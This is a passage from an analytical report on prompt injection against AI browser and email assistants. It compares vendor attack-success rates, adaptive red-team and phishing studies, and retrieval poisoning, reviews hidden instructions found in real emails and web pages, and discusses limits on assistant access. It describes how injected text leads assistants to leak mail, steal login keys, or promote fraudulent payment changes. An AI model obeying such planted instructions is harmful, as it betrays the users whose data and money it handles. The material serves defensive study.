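Anthropic has published more of these measurements for its browser extension than any other vendor discussed here. The first came from the extension's pilot in August 2025 and used 123 test cases. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reported that new safety measures cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% when the extension acted autonomously. Willison called the 11.2% rate "catastrophic". On a smaller test of four browser-specific attack types, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

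By November 2025 Anthropic had built an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, and gave it 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, its newest model at the time, the attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the pilot and 1.4% with improved ones. The rates for the older Sonnet 4.5 were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The original safeguards therefore barely helped against this attacker, and most of the reduction came from the improved ones. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

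The company's newer models eventually resisted every attack in its older test even without filters, so it stopped using that test. Professional red-teamers, people paid to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, then supplied stronger attacks. These are the main results:

| Date | Attacks | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Claude in the pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
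| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
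| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The figures in the table can't be read as a record of progress because the tests changed. Opus 4.8 had a higher attack success rate (31.5%) than the pilot version a year earlier, but it faced attacks that professionals had refined against its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7. It had scored near zero on Anthropic's previous browser test. Between November and August, Anthropic also changed the system that judged whether attacks had succeeded, and it began running the models with extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before acting. With thinking, 31.5% of the browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 17.8% without it, but in coding tasks thinking made the model safer.

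Opus 4.5 is the only model in the table that faced both the automated attacks and the red-teamers' attacks. In November 2025, the best available filters cut its attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Against the newer attacks, according to Anthropic, the strongest safeguards from that month cut the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The changes in grading and thinking make the comparison inexact, but they seem unlikely to explain so large a difference between the two reductions. More probably, the filters worked against the attacks known at the time but missed most of the new ones.

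That history is a reason for caution about the zeros, though the newer protections also differ in kind because they include the check on actions. The two results for Opus 4.8 give some idea of what that check adds. Its scores without safeguards were identical in May and July, so Anthropic apparently used the same environments. With thinking on, the success rate under safeguards fell from 0.5% in May to 0.08% in July, when auto mode was running, or from about six successes to one in 1,290 attempts. With thinking off, however, successes rose from none to one, so the improvement is uncertain.

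In its advice to users of the extension, Anthropic puts the success rate for Opus 4.8 at "less than 0.08%". This figure reflects the single success in 1,290 attempts, which is 0.078%. Readers could easily assume such a precise figure came from a much larger experiment.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, doubted that safeguards close the gap left by a weaker model, since they are a patch applied when the product is deployed. That objection is fair for anyone who uses the model without the patch. Where the protection sits matters less to a user of Claude in Chrome, as long as it works and stays switched on.

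No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, with thinking on or off. Each setting was tested with 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 environments. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.23%. But attempts in the same environment are likely to resemble one another. If we count environments instead, the upper limit on the share of similar environments that are vulnerable is about 2.3%.

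Anthropic's more capable models weren't always harder to fool. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, but only 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. Auto mode's safeguards reduced both rates to zero. With the same safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, another of the strongest models. Anthropic checked those successful attacks by hand and described them all as low in severity.

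The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was right to treat the zero success rate for attacks as a big result. A year earlier, attacks on the extension had succeeded in about one in nine test cases, and those attacks were probably easier to resist. But Opus 5 achieved this result in auto mode, so a user who switches to the setting without checks loses part of the protection that was tested.

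### What 0.3% means when an attacker keeps trying

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't affect the chance of the next. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. In 1,000 attempts, it would be about 95%. Because sending email costs almost nothing, even a very low success rate looks alarming by this calculation.

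Injection attempts aren't independent. In the published results, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of ten would have been expected to succeed in about 40 of the 129 environments. Attempts succeeded in only 11, because a few environments accounted for most of the successes.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a benchmark of strong prompt injection attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts, which is fairly close to the measured rate, but 99% after 100.

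An assistant is evidently weaker in some situations than in others, and an average success rate doesn't show this. If an assistant always fell for an attack in 0.3% of situations and never in the rest, its average rate would be 0.3%, but repeating the attack 100 times in the same situation would gain the attacker nothing. With an average of 0.3%, an attacker who makes 100 tries without learning from the results could therefore have anywhere from a 0.3% to a 26% chance of at least one success.

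An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more than 26% of the time. Anthropic argues that real attackers have a harder time than its testers, since they don't know how the target has set up the assistant and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. Both points are fair for an attack on one particular company, but they are weaker for a product on public sale, because an attacker can subscribe to it, practise on their own mailbox and send a stranger only the finished email. Radware's researchers did much the same when they revised their attack on ChatGPT until it succeeded every time.

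An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can also send one email to many people. The expected number of successes is the average rate times the number of recipients, whether or not the attempts are independent. A rate of 0.3% among 10,000 users would mean about 30 victims. That would be a pessimistic estimate for today's mass mailings, because the 0.3% comes from tests in which professionals wrote the attacks and the model was certain or likely to encounter them.

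### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that has been public for a while faces attackers who have studied it, and a fixed list of old attacks doesn't represent what they would try. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) on this point. In that study, mentioned earlier, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve published defences tested. For most of the twelve, the researchers who proposed them had reported attack success rates near zero.

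Anthropic's coding tests showed a similar reversal. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed every time, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger automated attacker against Opus 4.6 and other past models. By May, this attacker had broken Opus 4.8 at least once in 57.5% of 40 coding scenarios with thinking on, and in 95% with it off. The February result had depended on a weaker attacker and had not revealed the limits of the model's resistance.

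Those attacks were made for code, but an agent that operates a graphical interface, as a browser agent does in webmail, has done no better. On such an interface, 17.8% of single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Opus 4.8 in May, filters lowered the success rate per attempt from 7.1% to 5.1%, but attacks eventually succeeded in eight of 14 scenarios with filters, compared with seven without. A filter of that quality delays a determined attacker but doesn't stop them. Opus 5 did much better in July, when attacks succeeded in one of 14 scenarios in every setting.

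The browser tests with the 129 environments are less demanding in this respect. Anthropic collected the attacks from red-teamers working against Opus 4.7, then reused them on other models, and warned that they might miss weaknesses specific to those models. If the July test used the same attacks, as the identical scores suggest, nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or to auto mode. The result is good evidence that the new defences stop strong existing attacks, but not that they would stop an attacker who had spent a month working on them.

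Comparisons between companies have been less flattering to Anthropic's competitors. Gray Swan built a newer benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 that had worked well across different models. Anthropic reported these chances that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts:

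| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the other models ran with whatever protections their public versions included. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the results, but the benchmark's mixed authorship makes them harder to dismiss. If an extension lets users choose the underlying model, their choice could change the risk by a factor of ten or more.

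OpenAI has published a much lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker. In a direct attack, the hostile text arrives in the chat itself. An email assistant faces indirect attacks, which reach the model through tools and outside content, and OpenAI found that these succeed more often. Sol's 3.1% attack success rate for single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark is therefore the better guide to email.

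OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol", and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those models, notes that resistance to indirect injection improved again.

### A contest to hijack an email assistant

Browser tests cover many kinds of website, so a mailbox is at most one setting among dozens. LLMail-Inject, a public challenge whose data Microsoft released, was entirely about email. Contestants wrote messages to a simulated assistant that could search mail and call tools, with defences in place, and they could revise their messages after each failure. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, break the results down by how far each message got:

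| Stage | Phase 1 (370,724 submissions) | Phase 2 (90,916 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| Email got past the defence | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Assistant called a tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

Full success required the assistant to send the right content to the right address. The success rates were below 1%, but there were still roughly 3,300 working attacks. The rates include every failed attempt contestants made while developing their attacks, so they measure how much work the attacks took. Someone who copied a finished attack would have succeeded far more often.

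In the first phase, only about 7% of the submissions that triggered a tool call achieved everything the contestant wanted, as the last two rows show. The rest count as failures in the contest, but they still matter for users, because an assistant that sends a garbled message to the wrong recipient has done something its user never asked for.

Hashmi and colleagues used the data to test filters. They report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the filter flags):

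F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter predicted which emails would get past the assistant's defence with an F1 score of 0.821 (1 is perfect) when it was tested on a random sample from both phases combined. The score fell to 0.457 when the filter was trained on the first phase and tested on the second. For predicting full success, it fell from 0.167 to zero. A random sample contains attacks similar to those in the training data, whereas a filter in use has to deal with whatever attackers write next. Many published accuracy figures for filters probably come from tests with the same flaw.

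False alarms were also a serious problem. One filter, trained on two collections of attacks and ordinary text, wrongly flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless passages containing suspicious-sounding words. Adding similar passages to the training data reduced the figure to 0.6%. Without that step, the filter would have been unusable on the mail of anyone who works in computer security or writes "please ignore my last message".

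Hashmi and colleagues' own design combines a text filter with predictions for each stage of the attack and a comparison between the user's request and the retrieved email. When set to keep false alarms low, it reached a mean F1 of 0.406 across five collections, which is still poor but better than the 0.216 reached by the best of five existing filters. On a collection of attacks published by NVIDIA, the new design detected 2.33% and the five existing filters detected none. GPT-4.1 mini, a small general-purpose language model, detected about 75% of the same attacks when simply asked to judge them, although it did worse than the new design on one of the other collections.

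Their results also give some support to checking the assistant's actions. In the second phase, predictions of whether an email that had passed the defence would trigger a tool call were very poor, with an F1 of 0.053. Once the assistant had called a tool, predictions of whether the message would go to the attacker's chosen address scored 0.939. That score makes the method look better than it is, because most of the tool calls probably had the attacker's address, which makes a high F1 easy to get. The chance that the filter ranks a true case above a false one was only 0.625, where guessing gives 0.5. The recommendation to check recipients and content before sending is still sensible, because the software can then inspect the exact message.

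### Persuasion and drafted replies

The most relevant experiment for a tool that only drafts email is a phishing study, *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026). It used the kind of email that fools people, excluding fake system messages and explicit orders to disregard earlier instructions. In one example, the sender posed as a colleague on a software project and asked for an access token needed for the next step.

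Each assistant received one email and chose an action, such as reporting it, archiving it, clicking a link or providing information. It could also draft a reply. Tan and colleagues counted an email as detected if the assistant reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed from the sender. They counted the assistant as complying if it chose to click or provide information, or wrote an unsafe draft. An unsent reply containing the token would therefore count as compliance.

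Six assistants first faced phishing emails from older public collections. They detected every one and complied with none, which in a conventional test would have been a perfect result. The researchers then had a language model write new emails and repeatedly revise its own writing instructions in response to how each assistant behaved. They scored the outcome as

J = 0.5 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × C + 0.2 × (1 − F1)

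where D is the detection rate, C is the compliance rate, and F1 also penalises the assistant for treating harmless mail as phishing. Zero is the safest score and 1 the worst. Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.12 on the first version of the new emails to 0.95 after the revisions. Kimi K2.5 also failed badly, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 missed many of the emails but complied less often. Claude Sonnet 5 detected every phishing email, including those written with the other assistants in mind, and never complied.

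Tan and colleagues also prepared one general set of instructions for writing the emails and tested it on nine more assistants without revising it further. Four of these assistants detected fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The emails that worked tended to look like the next step in work already under way. Urgency and appeals to authority, which staff training usually warns about, made the assistants more suspicious. When the emails sent to GPT-5.4 used these tactics instead of appearing to continue existing work, detection rose from 25% to 100%.

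Many of these percentages are multiples of one-twelfth, so each probably comes from only about a dozen phishing emails. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two assistants may therefore be chance, but the difference between Sonnet 5 and Qwen is much too large for that. It is also evidence against the idea that all assistants are equally vulnerable because they share an architecture.

Compliance in this test produces only a draft, so a user who reads each draft could still decide not to send it. But the draft would look like a helpful answer to a colleague, with the token already filled in, and only an attentive reader would wonder whether the colleague exists.

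### Whether the assistant finds the hostile email

Many experiments place the hostile text directly in the model's context, for example by making it the newest email and having the user ask about that email. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that this skips the search an assistant often has to run to find relevant messages in a large mailbox. A hostile message has no effect if the search doesn't return it.

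Assistants that search by meaning convert the question and each message into embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier, and retrieve the messages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Chang and colleagues tested attacks on this kind of search using 11 standard collections of documents. Hostile text with no special preparation never appeared in the top results for natural questions. When they added a short string of words chosen by computer to match an expected question, the search returned the text almost every time, across eight embedding models. Preparing the string cost as little as 21 cents per question.

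They then tested a complete system of several cooperating agents built on GPT-4o. The user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject, and a single poisoned email led the system to steal the keys the user's computer used to log in to other machines. The attack succeeded in up to 80% of trials according to the paper's introduction, or over 80% according to its abstract. GPT-4o is an old model and the system could run code, so the rate is a poor estimate for a current email extension. The finding about search should remain valid longer, because it doesn't depend on which model reads the results.

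However, the retrieval barrier protects users less when they ask for a reply to an open message, which they have already retrieved themselves, or for a summary of today's mail, which includes whatever arrived today. The kind of preparation Chang and colleagues describe would matter mainly when the assistant searches months of old mail for background.

Nearly all of these experiments end when the assistant finishes one task, so they also miss attacks that take effect later. An assistant that keeps notes about its user between sessions could save something from a hostile email and act on it weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't contain the email. A test that scores a single message would record that attack as a failure.

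### Low vendor figures and successful outside attacks

The dates explain much of the apparent conflict between Zenity's successful attack on Claude in Chrome and Anthropic's low rates. Zenity reported its attack in December 2025, when Anthropic's latest published success rate for attacks was 1.4%, for Opus 4.5. In the harder test of August 2026, the rate for the same model was 16.7% with the best safeguards of that period. A skilled team with time to revise its emails would probably get through defences of that standard. The 0% results are for later models with an added check on actions.

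Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 96.7% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached after many revisions of each email, also fits Anthropic's data. In the May browser test, attacks on that model succeeded 50.7% of the time without safeguards and 23.6% with them, so it was weak by Anthropic's own account. Unrevised emails succeeded only 0.67% of the time in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, so quoting just one of their two figures could make the model look almost defenceless or almost safe.

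The attack on the auto mode of Anthropic's coding tool succeeded in up to 80% of attempts and became public within a week of the near-zero figures for Chrome. That rate doesn't carry over to the extension, but it shows that an attack outside the tested set can succeed often. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts against the same mode suggest that such attacks aren't easy to find.

Outside researchers and vendors also measure different things. A researcher looks for a product's weakest point, works on it for as long as necessary and publishes if it breaks, while a vendor averages over many scenarios, including those where the assistant resists attacks well. The average is more useful to someone worried about hostile text in everyday mail. The worst case matters more for a chief executive or a journalist, whom an attacker might study for weeks.

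A stronger test would let outsiders attack the complete product and count their failures as well as their successes. Anthropic did part of this in May, when it had Gray Swan run a one-week contest with cash prizes. Experts attacked Opus 4.8 and other models without knowing which was which, and Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other companies. But only four of the 12 scenarios involved a browser, and the Claude models ran without the probes and other protections that customers get. Anthropic was still setting up a similar contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card in July.

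Almost none of these figures cover smaller companies' extensions built on a large developer's model. Anthropic's probes and action checks are part of its own products, and another company's extension that passes email to the same model may have weaker protections or none. If such an extension uses Opus 4.8, the 31.5% measured without safeguards is a more realistic starting estimate than 0.08%.

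## Hidden instructions found in real emails and web pages

The risk to users depends on how often attackers try prompt injection as well as how often it succeeds. Criminals have begun to try it, and in 2026 security companies found phishing emails with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Such emails still seem to be rare compared with those that hide text to confuse spam filters, and the companies have described attempts but no victims.

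### Phishing emails written for two readers

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda, which sells email security, described an email campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Each email had a password-protected attachment, which security filters have trouble inspecting, and included the password in the message. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details or malware. The email also contained hidden instructions that could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent.

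The sample looked like internal correspondence, according to Mascellino. Its sender and recipient were the same mailbox, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters based on sender reputation.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text that told a summarising assistant to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who did this might later send the supplier's money to the attacker.

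Mascellino reports that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and mentions no assistant that followed the instructions. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) likewise describes what attackers could try to do with the instructions. Barracuda's findings are therefore good evidence that attackers now write instructions for AI assistants, but they don't show that the attacks work.

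More than a year earlier, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had warned of a similar attack, in which a hostile email sits in the inbox until the assistant retrieves it as background, as in EchoLeak.

A second case followed within weeks. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security, another email security company, observed on 22 October. The attackers sent invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company, mostly to financial controllers. They posed as the target company's founders or chief executives, invented earlier replies to make the thread look established, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. These tactics are ordinary in invoice fraud, but the attackers also added something new, an invisible instruction for any AI agent that might summarise the email or act on it.

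### Why a scam might work better in a summary

Suppose an employee ignores an email about a supplier's new bank details because the sender's address looks odd. That afternoon, the employee asks an AI assistant what needs doing, and it lists "update supplier's payment details" between a meeting and a contract that needs a signature. The list doesn't show the odd address, and the request now comes from a tool that the employee chose and that is usually right.

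Arntz quotes Apollo Raines, a software developer, who says that people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". This opinion is plausible, but it doesn't come from an experiment on real employees. A summary might also make an employee more wary if it names the sender and so reminds them why the message seemed suspicious.

Researchers have shown that attackers can achieve the first step, getting a false statement into the summary. Arete's *Google Gemini Flaw Hijacks Email Summaries for Phishing* describes a flaw in Google's Gemini for Workspace that let instructions hidden in an email add a false warning to the assistant's summary. The warning could direct the user to a phishing site even if the email contained no link and the user opened no attachment.

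A summary can also leave out the visible message. ReversingLabs describes a test by the security company Forcepoint, in which an email contained hidden instructions for a summariser to report only the hidden text and mention neither the visible message nor the instructions. The model received 1,009 characters, but the user could see only 537. If the summariser obeyed, a user who read only the summary would not know what the visible message said.

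Even an extension that only shows text in a side panel is exposed to this kind of attack, because the employee makes the payment.

### Most hidden text in email isn't an instruction

Spammers hid text in emails long before language models existed. In July 2026 Barracuda reported more than a million phishing attacks that used "text salting". Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) explains that the attacker fills an email with harmless text that scanners can read but the recipient can't see. This makes the email look more legitimate to the filter. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) lists the attacks in a database of AI incidents because some of those filters use AI. But the hidden text contains no instructions for an AI assistant, so these emails shouldn't be counted as prompt injections.

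Companies use the term "prompt injection" differently, which makes their figures easy to misread. In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, who work for Sublime, described a fake cloud-storage notice that contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance message that contained a passage from a romance novel. They call both "indirect prompt injection", although neither contained an instruction. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* would call them scanner evasion, and applies that term to most of the invisible text that security teams find. Mimecast's distinction is more useful to someone deciding whether to install an email assistant, because a passage from a novel might make a summary strange but wouldn't make the assistant forward anything.

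Bertiger and Wescott say the more familiar kind of injection, which tries to make a model do something it shouldn't, makes up less than 1% of the total. They don't define the total, but they presumably mean everything Sublime classes as prompt injection. The filler may not achieve much. Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had found a few dozen unique cases in a single week, but added, "We did not see it work".

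Automated counts of hidden instructions can be badly misleading. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for a set of invisible characters that researchers had used to hide instructions from people but not from models. The first version of the search flagged emails containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those emoji, most of the remaining hits came from security products, mail providers and researchers running tests.

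Daily hits jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million on 9 February 2026 and reached 2.37 million on 26 February. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to assistants, so the raw count would have greatly overstated the number of injections. The senders were offering dubious business loans and had put an invisible character inside words like "funding" so that filters looking for those words would miss them.

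Microsoft looked at only a sample, so the rest could have included a few real injections. The October invoice fraud encoded its instruction in the same characters, so they can carry injections.

Some emails contain instructions meant for a security scanner rather than the user's assistant. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify it as benign. This is prompt injection in the strict sense, but if it had worked, it would only have let another phishing email reach the inbox.

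It can also be hard to tell what an attacker intended. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, analyse a phishing email with text that imitates information about the user's open browser tabs, and conclude that the attacker wanted to confuse an AI scanner. But the text breaks off mid-sentence and resembles background information a browser assistant might receive, so the attacker may have copied it by accident while using an AI tool to write the email. The researcher behind a 2025 case was more cautious. According to TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, the hidden text closely resembled a prompt, but the researcher allowed that it could be meaningless noise or a false trail.

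### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Public web pages are much easier to study than private mailboxes, and browser agents read both. In the largest count so far, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches by hand, reviewing similar ones in groups, to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss injections.

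In the archive they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Two search services for internet-connected machines supplied more examples, for a total of 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent aim, and some injections had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
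| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

Of the 13 injections in the last row, nine were requests for the developer's instructions and only four were for other secrets. Most of the injections in the other rows look like attempts by website owners to annoy or keep out programs that copy their pages. Owners placed 78.4% of all the injections, and visitors placed 1.4% through comments and other contributions. These motives don't carry over well to email, where a sender has no website to protect from copying, so the study is a poor guide to what a hostile email would try to do.

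About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An extension that reads a page's DOM wouldn't normally pass those headers to its model. Many of the other injections were in comments or data meant for search engines, which an extension might or might not pass on.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), including six in which the model recognised it as an injection. The rate was 3.9% for pages reduced to plain text, and 8% for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that could show a model that a passage was hidden, so an extension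 that simplifies a page before summarising it may make an injection more convincing.

The closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, obeyed the injections in only five of 800 runs. But that rate applies to injections found on the web, most of which were crude and repetitive. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The much higher rates in some laboratory tests came from attacks that researchers had refined against a particular model.

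### What Google's 32% rise measures

Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that injections it classed as malicious rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It first searched for common injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to check whether the text belonged naturally on the page, and then had people review the results.

Google classified hidden instructions as malicious if they were meant to steal data or destroy files. It separated these from pranks, requests that AI programs stay away, attempts to promote a business, and helpful notes from website owners who wanted AI summaries to include certain facts. One prank told assistants to change their tone of voice.

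Google doesn't give the number of malicious injections in either month, so the 32% increase could be a few extra pages or thousands. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each edition, which varies between two and three billion pages. Google found few data-theft attempts, and the example it shows was apparently a website author's experiment. It also found few signs of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025, which suggests that criminals had not yet adopted them on a large scale.

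The increase fits Google's expectation that attacks will become more common as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work. But two points in time are weak evidence of a trend, and Khodayari and colleagues found that injections tend to last. About two-thirds of the affected pages whose year-old versions they could retrieve already contained an injection.

Other companies have found individual examples. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint published evidence from real web pages in the same week as Google. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes injections that Palo Alto Networks saw in the wild. Khodayari and colleagues note that some of Unit 42's examples were disguised or appeared only when the page ran its code. A search for known phrases in stored pages could easily miss these.

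### Why attempts are easier to count than victims

An email security company sees a message on its way to the inbox but usually doesn't see what the user's assistant later does with it, so the company can report an attempted injection without knowing whether it succeeded. None of the field evidence described here comes from an assistant's own records.

The counts also leave out attacks that nobody recognised. Both web studies looked for familiar phrases, and many email scanners look for hidden text. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that a fake thread could mislead a summariser with text the recipient could see. A search for invisible characters would miss such an email. The web archive contains no private mailboxes and leaves out most social media.

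Barracuda, Sublime, Mimecast and Microsoft all sell email security, and Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* advertises protection against these attacks. This commercial interest gives more weight to Bertiger and Wescott's description of injection against agents that manage mailboxes as "mostly proof of concept". They wrote this in May, five months before their company found the invoice fraud, and expected real attacks to become common only once such agents were widely used.

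None of these reports confirms that a criminal has stolen mail through an email assistant. The thefts described earlier were researchers' demonstrations. The lack of known victims is some evidence that successful attacks are still uncommon, since widespread theft would probably have left traces. It is much weaker evidence that single, targeted attacks are rare, especially those that work through a misleading summary. If an employee paid an attacker because an assistant had listed the payment as a task, the company would probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud. An investigator would need to know what was in the summary to learn that the assistant had played a part.

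## Limiting what the assistant can read, load and send

Successful attacks can be hard to detect afterwards, and no vendor can promise that its model will resist every one, so developers also limit the damage an attack can do. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. Developers can similarly restrict which messages an email assistant reads, which web addresses it contacts and what it sends.

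### Before the assistant reads

The smallest useful amount of access is the thread the user has open. Google advises developers of Gmail add-ons to replace the full-mailbox scope with narrower ones, including one that gives temporary access only to the open message's details, such as its subject and recipients. Superhuman's assistant could leak so much because it had fetched everything from the past hour. If it had received only the open thread, it couldn't have leaked the others, even if the model had followed every injected instruction.

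An assistant limited to the open thread could still leak that thread, and a long one may have an internal discussion at the bottom that someone forwarded without thinking. The limit also makes the assistant less useful. In the earlier example of a supplier who wants a delivery date, it couldn't search older messages for a suitable day. A developer could let the user add particular messages to the context, which takes a few more clicks but lets the user, rather than the stranger, choose what the assistant reads.

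A read-only scope lets the assistant search the whole mailbox but not send mail, delete it or create filters. The user then has to paste in each reply by hand. Read-only access wouldn't have stopped the Superhuman leak or ShadowLeak, because in both cases the private text left in a web request rather than an email.

Administrators can restrict a browser agent by limiting the sites it can access, but not by setting scopes. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, they can give the Chrome extension a list of approved sites or block particular ones. The extension is off by default in organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Even after an owner turns it on, Anthropic blocks every site until the owner allows some.

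A list of permitted sites that leaves out webmail would have stopped the attacks in which instructions on a web page made Comet open the user's Gmail. A list that includes webmail protects much less, because the agent can email stolen text without leaving the site. It also might not have stopped Zenity's attack, since the attacker's code ran inside the user's session and sent the inbox from there. A short list also rules out open-ended research, which is one of the main reasons to use a browser agent.

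Users can get some of the same protection by keeping the agent away from their logged-in mail, for example by using a separate browser profile, as Anthropic recommends. OpenAI advised users of its discontinued ChatGPT agent to log out of sites when they had finished and to enable only the apps a task needed. That agent kept cookies between sessions, so someone who signed in to webmail for one task could still be signed in during a later, unrelated task.

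If the agent's browser isn't signed in to webmail and has no mail connector, a hostile page can't make the agent read or send the user's email, but the agent can't help with email either. Someone who wants both email help and this protection could use one browser profile only for mail and another for the rest of the web. They would lose features that combine the two, such as Superhuman Go's search for emails that might help answer a bad review.

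### Removing text the user cannot see

Attackers can put instructions in tiny or white-on-white text that the user is unlikely to see, as The Record notes in its report on ShadowLeak. One defence is to give the model only what the user can see.

Removing hidden text is difficult because the innerText property described earlier leaves out elements that the page hides, but not white letters on a white background, which a browser treats as displayed text. To catch those, the software has to compare colours, sizes and positions, or read the message from a screenshot. Honest senders also hide text. Newsletters often include an invisible line that appears only in the inbox preview, but removing it would rarely make a reply worse.

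The larger problem is that an attacker doesn't need hidden text. The EchoLeak email read like an ordinary request to a colleague, and PromptArmor's attack on Superhuman worked without the user opening the message. Removing hidden text is worthwhile because it gives a careful reader a fair chance of noticing an attack, but it does much less for someone who asked for a summary to avoid reading the email.

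### While the answer appears

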